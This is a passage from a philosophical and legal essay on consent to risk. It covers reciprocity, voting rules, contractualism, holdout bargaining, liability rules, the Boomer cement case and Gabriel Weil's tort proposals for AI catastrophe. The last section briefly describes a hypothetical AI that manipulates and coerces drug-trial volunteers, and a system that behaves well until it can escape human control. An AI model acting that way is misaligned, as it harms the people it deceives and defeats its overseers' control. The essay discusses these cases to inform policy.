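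On Fletcher's theory, such people have not waived any security, because they do not drive. He considers treating every risk to a non-participant as non-reciprocal, which would entitle them to compensation from even a careful driver who hit them. But he also explains the reservoir case partly by custom, since the miners were not used to the danger of flooding and would not have seen it as part of their way of life. That reasoning protects an established community from an unusual newcomer, but it does much less to protect an unusual minority such as buggy users, because cars are customary in most places.

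Hansson's rule faces this difficulty because it protects everyone. If even one person gets nothing from the system that she would recognise as good, it does not work to her advantage by her own values, and nobody may expose her to its risks, whether or not she objects. A regulator who took her values seriously might therefore have to ban driving wherever she travelled. Such cases are rarer than under a rule of consent, because somebody else makes the decision and a whim or a grudge no longer counts. But in a country of ten million people, someone will almost certainly really lose from the system.

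The obvious remedy is to give such people something they do value. Wider road shoulders would help the Amish, and medical care or land might too. That would put many dissenters ahead, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks cars are destroying the only kind of community worth living in and who sees an offer of money as part of the problem. The regulator can either close the road or discount her objection, in which case "advantage" no longer means what is good for her as she sees it. Some philosophers would instead ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the general rules under which people drive, a test that does not require each person to come out ahead.

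### When the exchange works

Despite these difficulties, mutual exposure convincingly justifies much everyday risk. It works best when people impose similar risks on one another. If each of the hundred towns has one equally dangerous plant, a resident can see that she bears no more risk than anyone else, without anyone having to put a monetary value on her life. But if some towns have chemical plants and others have noisy airports, someone has to decide how much lost sleep is as bad as a small chance of death.

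Reciprocity also requires that many people both impose the risk and bear it. Almost every driver endangers other drivers and is endangered by them. When a few people impose a risk on everyone else, as pilots do on people on the ground, those at risk can get only a share of the benefits in return, and they depend on others to provide it. This is one reason reciprocity may not cover catastrophic risk from a handful of AI companies.

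Repetition makes the benefits of a policy more reliable. Hansson gives the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, the law will almost certainly save lives. In a single choice, a 0.001 probability of an accident that kills fifty people has a lower expected toll than a 0.1 probability of one that kills one person, but nobody can know that choosing it will lead to fewer deaths. Repeated exchange also lets people correct unfairness. A town that hosted the last dangerous plant can reasonably ask another to host the next. A country that needs only one nuclear waste repository has no second site to complete the exchange, so it has to repay the host in some other way.

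Finally, some people have to survive to enjoy the gains. In the hundred towns, a million residents each face an independent one-in-a-million risk every year, so the plants kill about fifty people in fifty years. Those fifty do not get their fair share of the benefits, even though they faced the same odds as everyone else. But nearly all the others remain, and they can support the families, fit better filters or decide that the benefits were not worth it. A one-in-a-million yearly risk of a single accident that would kill all million residents has the same expected toll, but the accident would leave nobody to compensate or to learn from the mistake.

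Hansson says that some extreme effects, such as a nuclear war, cannot be levelled out even if every human decision followed the same rule. Steigleder likewise requires special justification for any risk that could harm very many people at once, even if it looks controllable. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes more generally that it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm beyond what people could realistically repair. A town can rebuild after one factory fire and perhaps after ten, but if every building burns on the same night, it may need outside help.

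## Agreeing to rules instead of acts

The fertiliser factory's neighbours will probably never all agree to every factory, road and airport that might endanger them, but they might agree on how to decide which ones to allow. For example, they could adopt a rule that a factory may open if most of the town votes for it and nobody's yearly risk of death exceeds one in a million. A neighbour who later opposed a particular factory could complain about the result, but she would already have agreed to the procedure that produced it.

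In *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962) developed this idea into a theory of constitutions. They asked which voting rules a person would choose for her society if she couldn't predict which side she would be on in later votes. Their theory covers government decisions of all kinds, but one of their examples is a smoking chimney.

### The cost of being outvoted

The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* compares two costs of a voting rule. The external cost is what a person expects to lose through decisions that others make against her interests. It falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and it reaches zero at unanimity, since she can then block anything that would harm her. The decision cost is the time and effort she expects to spend reaching agreement. It rises with the number of people who must agree, and steeply near unanimity.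 If half the votes are enough, the others can replace anyone who asks too much for her support, but if they need every vote, they have to bargain with her. A rational person would choose the rule with the lowest total cost.

Suppose there are 100 voters and a proposal needs *k* votes to pass. Let the external cost be 100 − *k* units and the decision cost *k*²/100 units. Raising *k* by one lowers the external cost by one unit and raises the decision cost by about *k*/50 units. These changes are equal at *k* = 50, so the best rule requires 50 votes. If the external cost doubles to 200 − 2*k*, each extra vote lowers it by two units, and the best rule requires all 100 votes.

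| Votes required | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if external cost doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 99.01 | 198.01 |
| 25 | 75 | 6.25 | 81.25 | 156.25 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 125 |
| 75 | 25 | 56.25 | 81.25 | 106.25 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first result seems to support majority rule only because of the numbers chosen. Even with these numbers, the total cost is 75.01 whether the rule requires 49 votes or 51. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing in their analysis that makes a bare majority special.

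They did expect people to want different rules for different kinds of decision. A person would accept high decision costs in return for something close to a veto where a decision could severely harm her. Their example is a town changing the permitted use of a piece of land, which may need the agreement of nearly all the nearby owners. A factory that might kill its neighbours seems to belong in the same category, so the model partly supports a veto over serious risks.

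That support stops just short of unanimity. With the doubled external cost, requiring 99 votes gives a total cost of 100.01, only 0.01 more than requiring all 100. If the last voter's power to hold out for better terms added even 0.02 to the decision cost, requiring 99 votes would be the better rule. Buchanan and Tullock thought the cost of bargaining under unanimity might approach infinity in large groups.

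The model also depends on what happens if people fail to agree. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock discuss a plant whose smoke dirties the surrounding houses. They suggest that everyone could agree to tax the residents and use the money to compensate the plant's owners for fitting a device that reduces the smoke. The owners' consent is needed because they are already free to pollute. A consent-based ethics of risk assumes the opposite, that the owners may not pollute until the residents agree. Unanimity protects whoever benefits from the existing arrangement, so it can't settle which side needs the other's permission.

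### Who chooses the rule

The calculation also shows only what one person would choose. Another voter might expect to lose more from being outvoted and want a rule of 80 votes, so the group would need a second rule for choosing between 50 and 80. If a majority chose, it could impose the voting rule that suited it, and the minority would again bear an external cost. Choosing the second rule would require a third, and so on, which Buchanan and Tullock call an "infinite regression".

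They stop the regress by assuming unanimity at the constitutional stage, where people choose the rules for all later decisions. If everyone accepts the constitution, nobody has imposed it on anyone. In Essential Scholars' (2023) restatement of Buchanan's view, people would agree unanimously to conditions under which later policies could pass with less than unanimous consent.

People should find it easier to agree on rules than on a particular factory. A person who doesn't know where future factories will stand has little reason to favour a rule that suits one district. She can expect to win some votes and lose others, so she will look for a rule that works well on average. Buchanan and Tullock compare her to someone discussing the rules of a game before play begins. People may still disagree, but mainly about how a rule would work in practice, which they can discuss.

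Asking for consent to a constitution once takes far less work than asking for consent to every new factory, but each person can still veto the constitution. If each of 10,000 people would refuse a particular factory with probability 1 in 1,000, they would have to be about fourteen times less likely to refuse the constitution for there to be an even chance of unanimity. They might be, since a constitution that permits thousands of useful activities offers something to almost everyone. But anyone who can block all of those activities by refusing can also demand more for agreeing.

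The United States had this problem in the 1780s. Its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, could be amended only if all thirteen states agreed, and in 1782 Rhode Island's refusal defeated a proposed import duty that would have given Congress a steady income. The convention of 1787 broke the unanimity rule by writing a new constitution that would take effect among the states that accepted it, once nine had done so. Rhode Island held out until 1790 and joined only after the Senate had voted to cut off trade with it.

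Buchanan and Tullock also acknowledge that their analysis has little relevance to a society with sharp, lasting divisions in which one group already has a clear advantage, because people can then predict who will win. Risk often divides people in this way. Someone who has weak lungs or owns a house in a valley where smoke collects knows that she will suffer more than others from almost any factory. She would have good reason to reject a rule that seemed fair to people who couldn't tell how it would affect them.

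### People who never agreed

Nobody alive today took part in the American convention, and most people are born under rules that others made. In 1748, David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to such rules by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship while asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. A neighbour who would have to leave her job and family to escape the town's rules about factories is in a similar but less dire position.

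Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that constitutions should expire after nineteen years so that each generation could make its own. This would answer the complaint about inherited rules, but if every renewal required unanimity, one person could end the constitution. If a majority could renew it, the people who voted against it would live under rules they had rejected.

Buchanan and Tullock use "conceptual unanimity" as a standard for judging whether a change in the rules is an improvement, and don't claim that everybody actually agreed. This makes the consent hypothetical, so a neighbour's real refusal can't stop the rule. If a theorist tells her that she would have accepted the rule if she hadn't known where she would live, she may reply that she does know where she lives, and that people in that imagined position would not have to breathe the emissions.

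### A veto for reasonable objections

Contractualist philosophers avoid claiming that anyone has actually agreed to their principles. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if it is permitted by a principle that no one could reasonably reject. Each person's objection to a principle counts separately, and a single reasonable objection is enough to veto it.

The contractualist decides whether an objection is reasonable by comparing it with the objections other people would have to the alternatives. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache each. Ann's claim is stronger than any other single person's, so she should be saved, however many others there are. Their headaches don't add up to a stronger claim because nobody suffers all of them.

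For the same reason, a principle could protect the woman whose house receives all the factory's emissions. Her objection is much stronger than any single farmer's, and the farmers can't outweigh it by combining their losses. But a neighbour who wants to block the factory out of spite, or to extract a payment, has no reasonable objection to a principle that permits such factories.

Counting only reasonable objections takes control away from the person who objects. An infant can have a reasonable objection she cannot express, and a loud refusal may not count if it is unreasonable. Somebody has to compare the objections, and a neighbour who thinks they compared them badly has no further power to stop the factory. Contractualism therefore requires a justification to each person, but not each person's actual consent.

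It can also bring the paralysis back. If a principle permits driving, some people will eventually die on the road, and death is worse than anything a single person would lose by having to walk. If those deaths give the victims a decisive objection, nobody may drive. Fried argues that many contractualist principles add up gains and losses across people without saying so, and that the rest would "rule out all action" if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct.

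### Prospects before and results after

Whether contractualism forbids driving depends on when we measure people's objections. *Ex post* contractualists ask how badly the worst-off person fares in the outcome. *Ex ante* contractualists look at each person's prospects before anyone acts, and discount her objection by the probability that she will be harmed. Scanlon first took the *ex post* view but has since changed his position, crediting the work of the philosopher Johann Frick.

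Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the *ex ante* view. As Rüger recounts it, one of his cases concerns a million children who will all die of a virus unless they get one of these vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child, but each child is left with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying.
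- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed, but does nothing for 1,000 others, whose identities the doctors already know.

An *ex post* contractualist compares the worst results. With Vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will die, and the chance that none will is less than 1 in 10<sup>434</sup>. Death is worse than a paralysed leg, so she chooses Vaccine 1. She also has little reason to prefer either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3 to the other, since children die under both.

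An *ex ante* contractualist considers one child at a time. Rüger supposes that a healthy life is worth 10 to Ann, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her a certain 8, and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected value of 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. If Ann were the only child, a doctor who cared about her would choose Vaccine 2. Every other child has the same prospects, so a doctor who chooses Vaccine 2 can tell each family that he did what was best for their child on the information he had. If he chose Vaccine 3, he could not say that to the 1,000 families whose children he knew it would not protect. The *ex ante* view therefore ranks Vaccine 2 first, Vaccine 1 second and Vaccine 3 last.

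This view handles the factory case well because, unlike conventional risk analysis, it considers how the danger is spread. If all the emissions go to one house, the woman who lives there has an objection 10,000 times stronger than any neighbour would have if the emissions were spread among everyone.

Rüger objects that the *ex ante* view gives too much importance to ignorance. In his main counterexample, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he kills the person in the one weak box or shoots at the other 25. Those 25 would survive with a permanent but fairly minor disfigurement that reduces the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. Each hostage's expected value is then about 9.62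 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so the *ex ante* view requires you to let one hostage die. Rüger can't see why painting the glass should make this difference.

The same thing could happen with the factory. Suppose the chimney sends all its emissions to one house, but nobody knows which. As far as each neighbour can tell, she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of living there, and therefore a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by the emissions each year. No neighbour now has a strong objection, although one of them is in as much danger as before. The owners would also have a reason not to measure the wind, because doing so could identify the house and bring the objection back.

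Frick has a partial answer. He discusses a vaccine that will fail certain children, whom the doctors could identify only with a very expensive test. He thinks the doctors may go ahead without the test because there are justifiable limits on what they must spend on information. This suggests the factory's owners would have to carry out a wind study if it were cheap. If no study could identify the house, though, the *ex ante* view would still permit the emissions. A third view, which *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* calls "objective ex ante contractualism", discounts objections by the objective risk instead of by what people know. It could restore the woman's strong objection, but the owners might be unable to act on it without knowing whose it was.

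Endörfer argues that the *ex ante* view also can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. If a neighbour's risk was acceptable before the factory opened, her later illness doesn't change the prospects that justified the risk.

Frick concedes that the view sometimes goes too far in protecting one person. Suppose a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner or use the money to cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 per cent for each of 1,000 others. The trapped miner has the strongest individual claim, but the safety work would save about 20 lives. Frick thinks that at some number of expected deaths the safety work should come first, and he appeals to a principle outside contractualism, based on the overall loss of life. This seems sensible, but it means that enough small claims can outweigh a large one after all. Rüger doubts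 that contractualism is worth much as a separate theory if its defenders can borrow such a principle whenever it gives the wrong answer.

### Judging the whole practice

Traffic consists of millions of separate trips, unlike vaccination, which is a single decision by one agency. In *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk* (2017), the philosopher Aaron James argues that systematically exposing people to risk can be unjust even if no harm follows and no individual is to blame. He holds that the society that maintains the practice has a collective duty of care. Private Law Theory's *Is Systemic Risk Special?* (2024), which introduces the paper, cites Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that tort law grew out of "isolated, ungeneralized wrongs" such as assaults, but that courts had come to deal mostly with railroads, factories and similar businesses.

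James's approach suits a proposal about rules. The town has to justify its speed limits and crossings to every resident, but a driver doesn't have to justify each trip to them. A resident can no longer stop a particular driver, but can have a complaint against the town, which can reduce the total risk from traffic.

People choosing rules would not necessarily want the lowest possible risk, however. Maffettone and Muldoon (2020), in *On the Normative Relevance of Systemic Risk*, define systemic risk as risk that people can't really hedge or protect themselves against, and argue that a society with too little of it stagnates. They mean the "creative destruction" by which new businesses replace old ones. The argument is more persuasive for job losses than for deaths, but even a cautious person might accept some danger from new technology to get better medicine later.

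### Different attitudes to risk

How much danger she would accept depends partly on her attitude to risk, and Hansson doubts that people with different attitudes would reach an agreement. Suppose two people are considering a rule that permits factories like the one in the example. Neither knows where she will live, and each expects to gain $30 a year and face a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death. The first person judges the rule by its average outcome. If she values her death at a loss of $10 million, the risk counts as a $10 loss each year, so she is $20 ahead and accepts. The second compares the worst outcome under each rule and refuses, because dying is worse than going without $30.

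Discussion, which Buchanan and Tullock expected to settle disagreements about rules, doesn't help here because these two agree about all the facts. Hiding their addresses from them doesn't help either, since neither is favouring her own house. A theorist could go further and imagine people who don't know their own attitudes to risk, but would then have to say how those people would choose. John Rawls thought people choosing principles of justice without knowing their place in society would guard against the worst position, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average welfare.

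If the theorist gives everyone the same decision rule, they will all agree. But Hansson points out that the rule then solves the problem, and the contract adds very little. One person applying the rule alone would reach the same answer as 10,000 people applying it together.

*Ex ante* contractualists face a version of this difficulty. When they treat a 0.1 per cent chance of death as giving a child 0.1 per cent of the objection she would have to certain death, they have already chosen a way of weighing risks. A very cautious parent might reject it and prefer the certainty that her child's leg will be paralysed to any avoidable chance of the child's death. If a clinic had both vaccines, it could let her choose the first for her own child and give the second to everyone else's. But the factory's neighbours all breathe the same air, so whichever rule the town adopts, some of them will have to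 live with a risk, or a ban, that they would have rejected.

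## Holdouts and compensation

A neighbour who would vote against a factory might still accept it if paid. If the factory benefits its owners more than it harms its neighbours, the owners can afford to pay everyone to agree, so a veto need not stop useful projects. The difficulty is holdouts, people who refuse to agree either because they really object or because they want a higher payment.

Suppose a new plant would gain its owners $1,500,000 and cost each of 1,000 neighbours $1,000 in dirt, noise and worry. The neighbours would lose $1,000,000 in total, so the owners could compensate them fully and keep $500,000. But the neighbours know about this surplus, and any one of them can stop the plant. If each demands $1,600, the owners would have to pay $1,600,000, so they drop the plan. Everyone is then worse off than if each neighbour had asked for $1,400.

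The owners could meet some of these demands and still profit. If 833 neighbours insist on $1,600 and the rest accept $1,000, the owners still make $200, but one more such demand would put them at a loss. If everyone else has signed for $1,000, the last neighbour can ask for almost $501,000, so each neighbour has a reason to sign late.

### Conviction and price

Some people would refuse any sum, such as a woman who believes that nobody should trade a child's lungs for money. A neighbour who demands $1,600 for a loss of $1,000 has no such objection, and would be better off with the plant even if paid only $1,100. A rule of actual consent lets either of them stop the plant. Money can satisfy the neighbour, but the woman might want a better filter or a different site.

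Bargaining for more money is not obviously wrong, which weakens the case for overruling neighbours who bargain while respecting those who refuse on principle. The plant cannot open without the neighbours' consent, and if they all accept $1,000, the owners keep the entire gain. A neighbour who holds out for $1,250 is only asking the owners to split that gain evenly.

It is also hard to tell these people apart. A night-shift worker whose sleep the plant would ruin may really lose $1,600, and she will make the same claim as the bargainer. Raising the offer does not reveal who is bargaining, and the bargainer may conclude that waiting will bring a higher offer.

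If the owners knew that every neighbour would lose exactly $1,000, they could offer each of them $1,100 and refuse to negotiate. Neighbours who believed the offer was final would sign, unless they objected on principle. This approach is much harder when losses differ and only the neighbours know what they are.

### What happens as numbers grow

The economist Ronald Coase suggested that people who can bargain with negligible effort and expense will arrange payments that lead to the efficient outcome. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, and Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, showed that such bargaining can fail badly in large groups if each member has a veto and is the only one who knows what she stands to lose.

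Rob's case is close to that of the fertiliser factory Neeman (1999) describes in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*. Each resident of a town has a right to a clean environment, so a firm that wants to pollute has to compensate every one of them. The residents overstate their losses to get more money, and in a large town the firm cannot pay them all and still make a profit. Mailath and Postlewaite prove more generally that when a yes-or-no decision needs everyone's agreement, the probability that a group agrees to a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the group grows.

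*Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations* (Dearden 1997) lists the conditions behind both results. Each person's valuation is private and independent of everyone else's, and participation is voluntary. The budget must balance without outside money, and the organisers cannot exclude anyone from the project's effects.

A small example shows how these conditions lead to failure. Suppose each neighbour loses either $200 or $1,000, with equal probability, and the plant gains $800 per neighbour. The average loss is $600, so in a large town the plant is almost certainly worth building. The owners cannot afford to pay everyone $1,000. If they offered to pay each person her actual loss, the people who lose $200 would claim to lose $1,000.

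A low-loss neighbour who claimed a high loss would receive $800 more than her real loss whenever the plant went ahead, so the owners have to offer her the same amount for telling the truth. Because low and high losses are equally common, the owners can expect to pay about one such bonus for every high loss, which means each high loss counts as $1,800 in their budget instead of $1,000. The average cost per neighbour is then (1,800 + 200) ÷ 2, or $1,000, but the owners have only $800 per neighbour.

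They can proceed only when high losses happen to be unusually rare. Across the cases in which the plant goes ahead, high-loss neighbours can make up at most 37.5 per cent of the town on average. Large towns seldom depart so far from an even split. The last column gives the best result that any bargaining procedure could achieve in this example:

| Neighbours | Chance that the plant is worth building | Highest possible chance that all agree |
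|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.5% | 49% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | less than 1 in 100 trillion |

This example strengthens the paralysis argument, because the veto blocks the plant even though nobody objects on principle and everyone would accept $1,000. The earlier estimate, that 10,000 people would all agree in one case out of 22,000, assumed that a few were inclined to refuse. A cleverer mediator would not help, because the result covers every procedure that meets the conditions. The result does assume that people lie whenever they gain from it, and many real neighbours are more honest.

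Hidden losses can also spoil a bargain between only two parties. Goldlücke and Schmitz (2018), in *Pollution claim settlements reconsidered*, study a firm and a single town that has the right to be free of pollution. If the town can pay the firm only up to a limit, then under the best available contract the firm produces too little when the town's loss is low.

### Dropping one of the conditions

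It is often unrealistic to assume that people's valuations are independent. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer 1998) gives the example of plants that emitted chlorofluorocarbons. Once scientists found that these gases were damaging the ozone layer, people's opinions of the plants were likely to move together. A mediator can then guess one person's answer from everyone else's, and use that guess to design payments that discourage lying. In Pesendorfer's model, a large group can agree to a plant whenever it is worth building, even though each member has a veto.

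The payments that achieve this are odd, however, because in the simplest version of the best scheme, people with high losses receive money only if everybody reports a high loss. In a large town that hardly ever happens, so a woman who suffers badly from the plant would usually get nothing. In the model, she still agrees because she has a tiny chance of an enormous payment and only the average payment matters to her, but a cautious person might refuse.

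Dearden drops a different condition by letting the organisers exclude people who will not pay, as with a toll road. People then have more reason to admit how much they value the project. The factory's owners do not have this option, because they cannot exclude anyone from the air.

Neeman divides the right so that the firm may produce up to some limit without asking, and each resident may veto anything above it. Residents who hold the whole right overstate their losses so that the firm will pay them more, and residents who hold none of it understate their losses so that they can pay the firm less to cut production. Under a divided right these incentives counteract each other, and for some limits the town and the firm can bargain voluntarily to the efficient level of production. In other cases no limit works and an arbitrator has to force people to agree, although Neeman shows that the coercion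 needed is "small" if lawmakers have divided the right well.

This is the most promising of the three changes for a defender of consent, because everyone keeps a veto over heavy pollution. But somebody has to choose the limit above which the veto applies, and a neighbour must breathe emissions below it whether she agrees or not. The right limit also depends on profits and losses that lawmakers cannot observe directly. Neeman answers that if any limit works, a range of limits usually does, so lawmakers could set a single limit for each broad class of cases.

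### Letting a court name the price

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) separates two decisions that a legal system has to make: first, who holds an entitlement, such as the right to pollute or the right to clean air, and then how to protect it.

Under a property rule, anyone who wants an entitlement has to buy it from its holder at a price she accepts, which "gives the seller a veto". A liability rule lets someone take or destroy the entitlement without her agreement if he pays a price that a court or other public body sets, even if she says she would have asked for more. The holder of an inalienable entitlement may not sell it, or may sell it only under certain conditions.

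Calabresi and Melamed use an imaginary tract called Guidacres to show why a society might want liability rules. A thousand people own one parcel each, and each values it at $8,000, or $8 million in all. A nearby town has 100,000 citizens who would each pay $100 to turn the land into a park, or $10 million in all. Everyone could gain from a sale, but the owners can guess that there is $2 million to spare, and if enough of them hold out for a share of it, there will be no park. Citizens may also claim not to want a park, hoping that others will pay for it. If the state sets the price of each parcel and taxes the citizens to cover it, nobody gains by exaggerating the value of their land or pretending not to want the park.

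In the example of the 1,000 neighbours, a court could fix the damages at $1,000 each. The owners would pay $1,000,000, keep $500,000 and open the plant. The woman who refused on principle would receive the same cheque as the bargainers and could no longer block the plant.

The court may also get the price wrong. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a landowner who says that his land is worth $12,000 to him, although his neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000. He may be holding out for more money or be attached to the land. Governments that take land usually pay its market value, knowing that this will be too little for some owners. If 200 of the 1,000 neighbours would lose $5,000 each and the rest $1,000 each, the plant would do $1.8 million of damage for a gain of $1.5 million. A court that priced every loss at $1,000 would still let it open, whereas under a property rule those 200 people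 would rightly have stopped it.

Calabresi and Melamed think a liability rule, which requires compensation after an injury, suits accidents better than a property rule. Under a property rule, every driver would have to buy the right to injure potential victims from them before she set out.

Inalienability raises a different doubt about consent, because it means that a willing agreement is not enough. Calabresi and Melamed argue that the state may do best to forbid a landowner from selling to a polluter, because the sale harms neighbours who have no part in it. They also discuss bans on selling a kidney or selling oneself into slavery. By similar reasoning, a legislature might forbid the fertiliser factory's owners from buying one woman's agreement to a 1 in 100 chance of death each year, particularly if she was poor enough to need the money.

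### Seven neighbours and a cement plant

New York's highest court had already made such a choice in 1970, when it ruled on a cement plant near Albany that covered neighbouring land with dirt and smoke and shook it with vibration. The company had invested more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. The trial court put the permanent damage to the seven plaintiffs' property at $185,000.

In *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co*, the existing rule would have entitled the neighbours to an order closing the cement plant. In an earlier case, the court had stopped a pulp mill worth more than $1 million from polluting a stream, even though the farmer downstream had lost little by comparison. Judge Bergan (1970) wrote for the majority, which abandoned this rule. The court would order the plant to stop, but lift the order once the company paid for the permanent damage.

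The plant had cost more than 240 times as much as the damage it did, so neighbours with the power to close it could have asked for many times their losses. Bergan considered giving the company eighteen months to solve the problem before closing the plant, but noted that the threat of closure would pressure the company to settle. He also doubted that any one company could develop the necessary technology in that time.

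Judge Jasen dissented and wanted the eighteen-month deadline. He accused the majority of "licensing a continuing wrong" and argued that the company would have no reason to reduce the dust once it had paid. Bergan thought that having to pay damages would encourage research. Jasen seems right about this plant, because after a single payment for all future harm, the company would save no more money by reducing its dust. Bergan's argument fits other companies better, since they could still avoid damages by acting early.

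Jasen also objected that the state constitution allows the taking of private property for public use, but not for a private company's profit. He worried about health too, since fine dust contributes to lung disease. The $185,000 covered only damage to the plaintiffs' land. Bergan left public health to the government and expressly allowed its agencies to seek their own remedies.

According to Wiki Law School's *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement*, all but one of the owners later settled, and the court ordered the last one to accept $175,000. That is nearly as much as the original estimate for all seven, so the amount a liability rule guarantees can depend heavily on who does the valuing.

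### Fear and the division of gains

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick takes seriously the proposal that people may cross any boundary set by others' rights if they pay full compensation, but he gives several reasons against allowing this in general.

One problem with full compensation is that it leaves the victim only as well off as before, so whoever crosses the boundary keeps everything the two of them could have gained from a deal. In the example of the 1,000 neighbours, damages of $1,000 each give the owners all of the $500,000 gain. A voluntary bargain would probably have given the neighbours part of it. A court could award $1,250 each instead, but it would then need a theory of fair shares as well as an estimate of the damage.

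Nozick's other main reason is fear. He imagines a man who breaks his arm in an accident and is content with the compensation. Someone then tells the man that he might break his arm next month and would pay him the same amount if he did. The man would spend the month afraid, and if the attack never came, he would get nothing for his fear. A society that permitted assault at a price would frighten everyone, including people who were never attacked, and no single attacker would have caused all that fear or could pay for it.

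The argument from fear is strong against assault, but its force against risk varies with how much people know and worry about the danger. If the neighbours feared the fertiliser factory's emissions, the argument would count against the factory even if the emissions never killed anyone, but it has little force against a much larger danger that nobody has heard of. The owners could also weaken the argument by not disclosing the risk, though staying silent can hardly give them a right to endanger people.

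According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick suggests that people might be allowed to do some very beneficial things without prior consent if negotiating it would cost more than paying compensation afterwards. He admits that he has no clear principle for identifying these cases, but the case of an owner who needs 10,000 signatures is a good candidate.

Nozick also thinks that if society forbids a man with epilepsy to drive because he might endanger others, it should compensate him for the disadvantage. This suggests that people who veto an ordinary and important activity may owe something to those they stop. A neighbour who had to pay towards the cost of her refusal would have less reason to bluff, but a poor neighbour with a serious objection might be unable to afford to refuse.

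### Paying for a death

Money can compensate someone whose roof is dirtied by emissions, but not someone killed by them, even if her family receives a payment. Zandvoort therefore demanded everyone's consent to irreparable harm.

Owners can avoid part of this difficulty by paying for the risk in advance, so that anyone the plant later kills will have been paid while alive. At the earlier price of $10 million per death, each of the factory's neighbours could receive $10 a year. Many people accept small dangers at roughly this price when they choose a job.

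The same price becomes less convincing as the risk grows. By this arithmetic, the woman who receives all the emissions should get $100,000 a year for her 1 in 100 chance of death. She might reasonably refuse, even if she would have accepted $10 for a 1 in a million chance. Most people would refuse any amount for certain death. A court that multiplied the usual price by her risk would therefore be pricing something she would not sell.

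Payment after the event also requires somebody who can pay. A company with $1 billion runs out of money after paying damages for 100 deaths at $10 million each. If it has no insurance, killing a million people would cost it no more than killing a hundred, so the threat of damages gives it no more reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one. After human extinction, nobody would be left to claim, award or pay damages.

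### Charging for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argued that developers of the most advanced AI systems should be liable for the harm they cause even if they have taken reasonable care, as people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger are.

Under negligence law, which Weil thought was the only clearly available route, a victim must prove that the developer was careless, and courts usually define carelessness narrowly. If a driver hits someone with a large SUV, a court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle. Similarly, a developer that had run the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if releasing the system had been a bad idea.

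In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that strict liability would not be enough, because most of the expected harm lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. He therefore proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a drug trial. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay the victims ordinary damages, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked by deploying a system willing to deceive and coerce people.

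According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, punitive damages are meant to make developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. Nobody can collect damages after the worst outcomes, so the damages awarded for near misses have to cover those harms too. How well this works depends on how common near misses are. Weil estimates that punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only up to ten times that amount if there are ten.

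If a developer and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion, and there were 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, Weil's proposal would cover $10 trillion of harm, or a million deaths at $10 million each. Human extinction would kill eight billion people, 8,000 times as many, so covering it in full would require eight million near misses for every extinction. The proposal could therefore greatly improve the incentives to prevent accidents on the scale of an industrial disaster or a bad epidemic, but it would cover only a tiny part of the cost of extinction.

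The most dangerous systems may also produce the fewest near misses. Weil points out that a system with a better understanding of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Companies might also learn to prevent small, expensive accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. A developer could train its system never to manipulate patients in drug trials without reducing its general willingness to deceive. In a reply under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil accepts this problem and wants damages to depend heavily on how much preventing that kind of accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. This is sensible, but a court would have to estimate that effect, which AI researchers are still working out how to measure.

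Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a talk in which Weil proposed that the amount rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Compulsory insurance helps ensure that victims can collect, and it gives insurers a reason to examine a model before its release. Developers could not release a model that no insurer would cover, so insurers would have something like the veto that the neighbours lost, although they would use it to protect their own money. Since an insurer cannot lose more than the policy promises, it has no financial reason to care whether an uninsurable disaster kills a million people or everyone.

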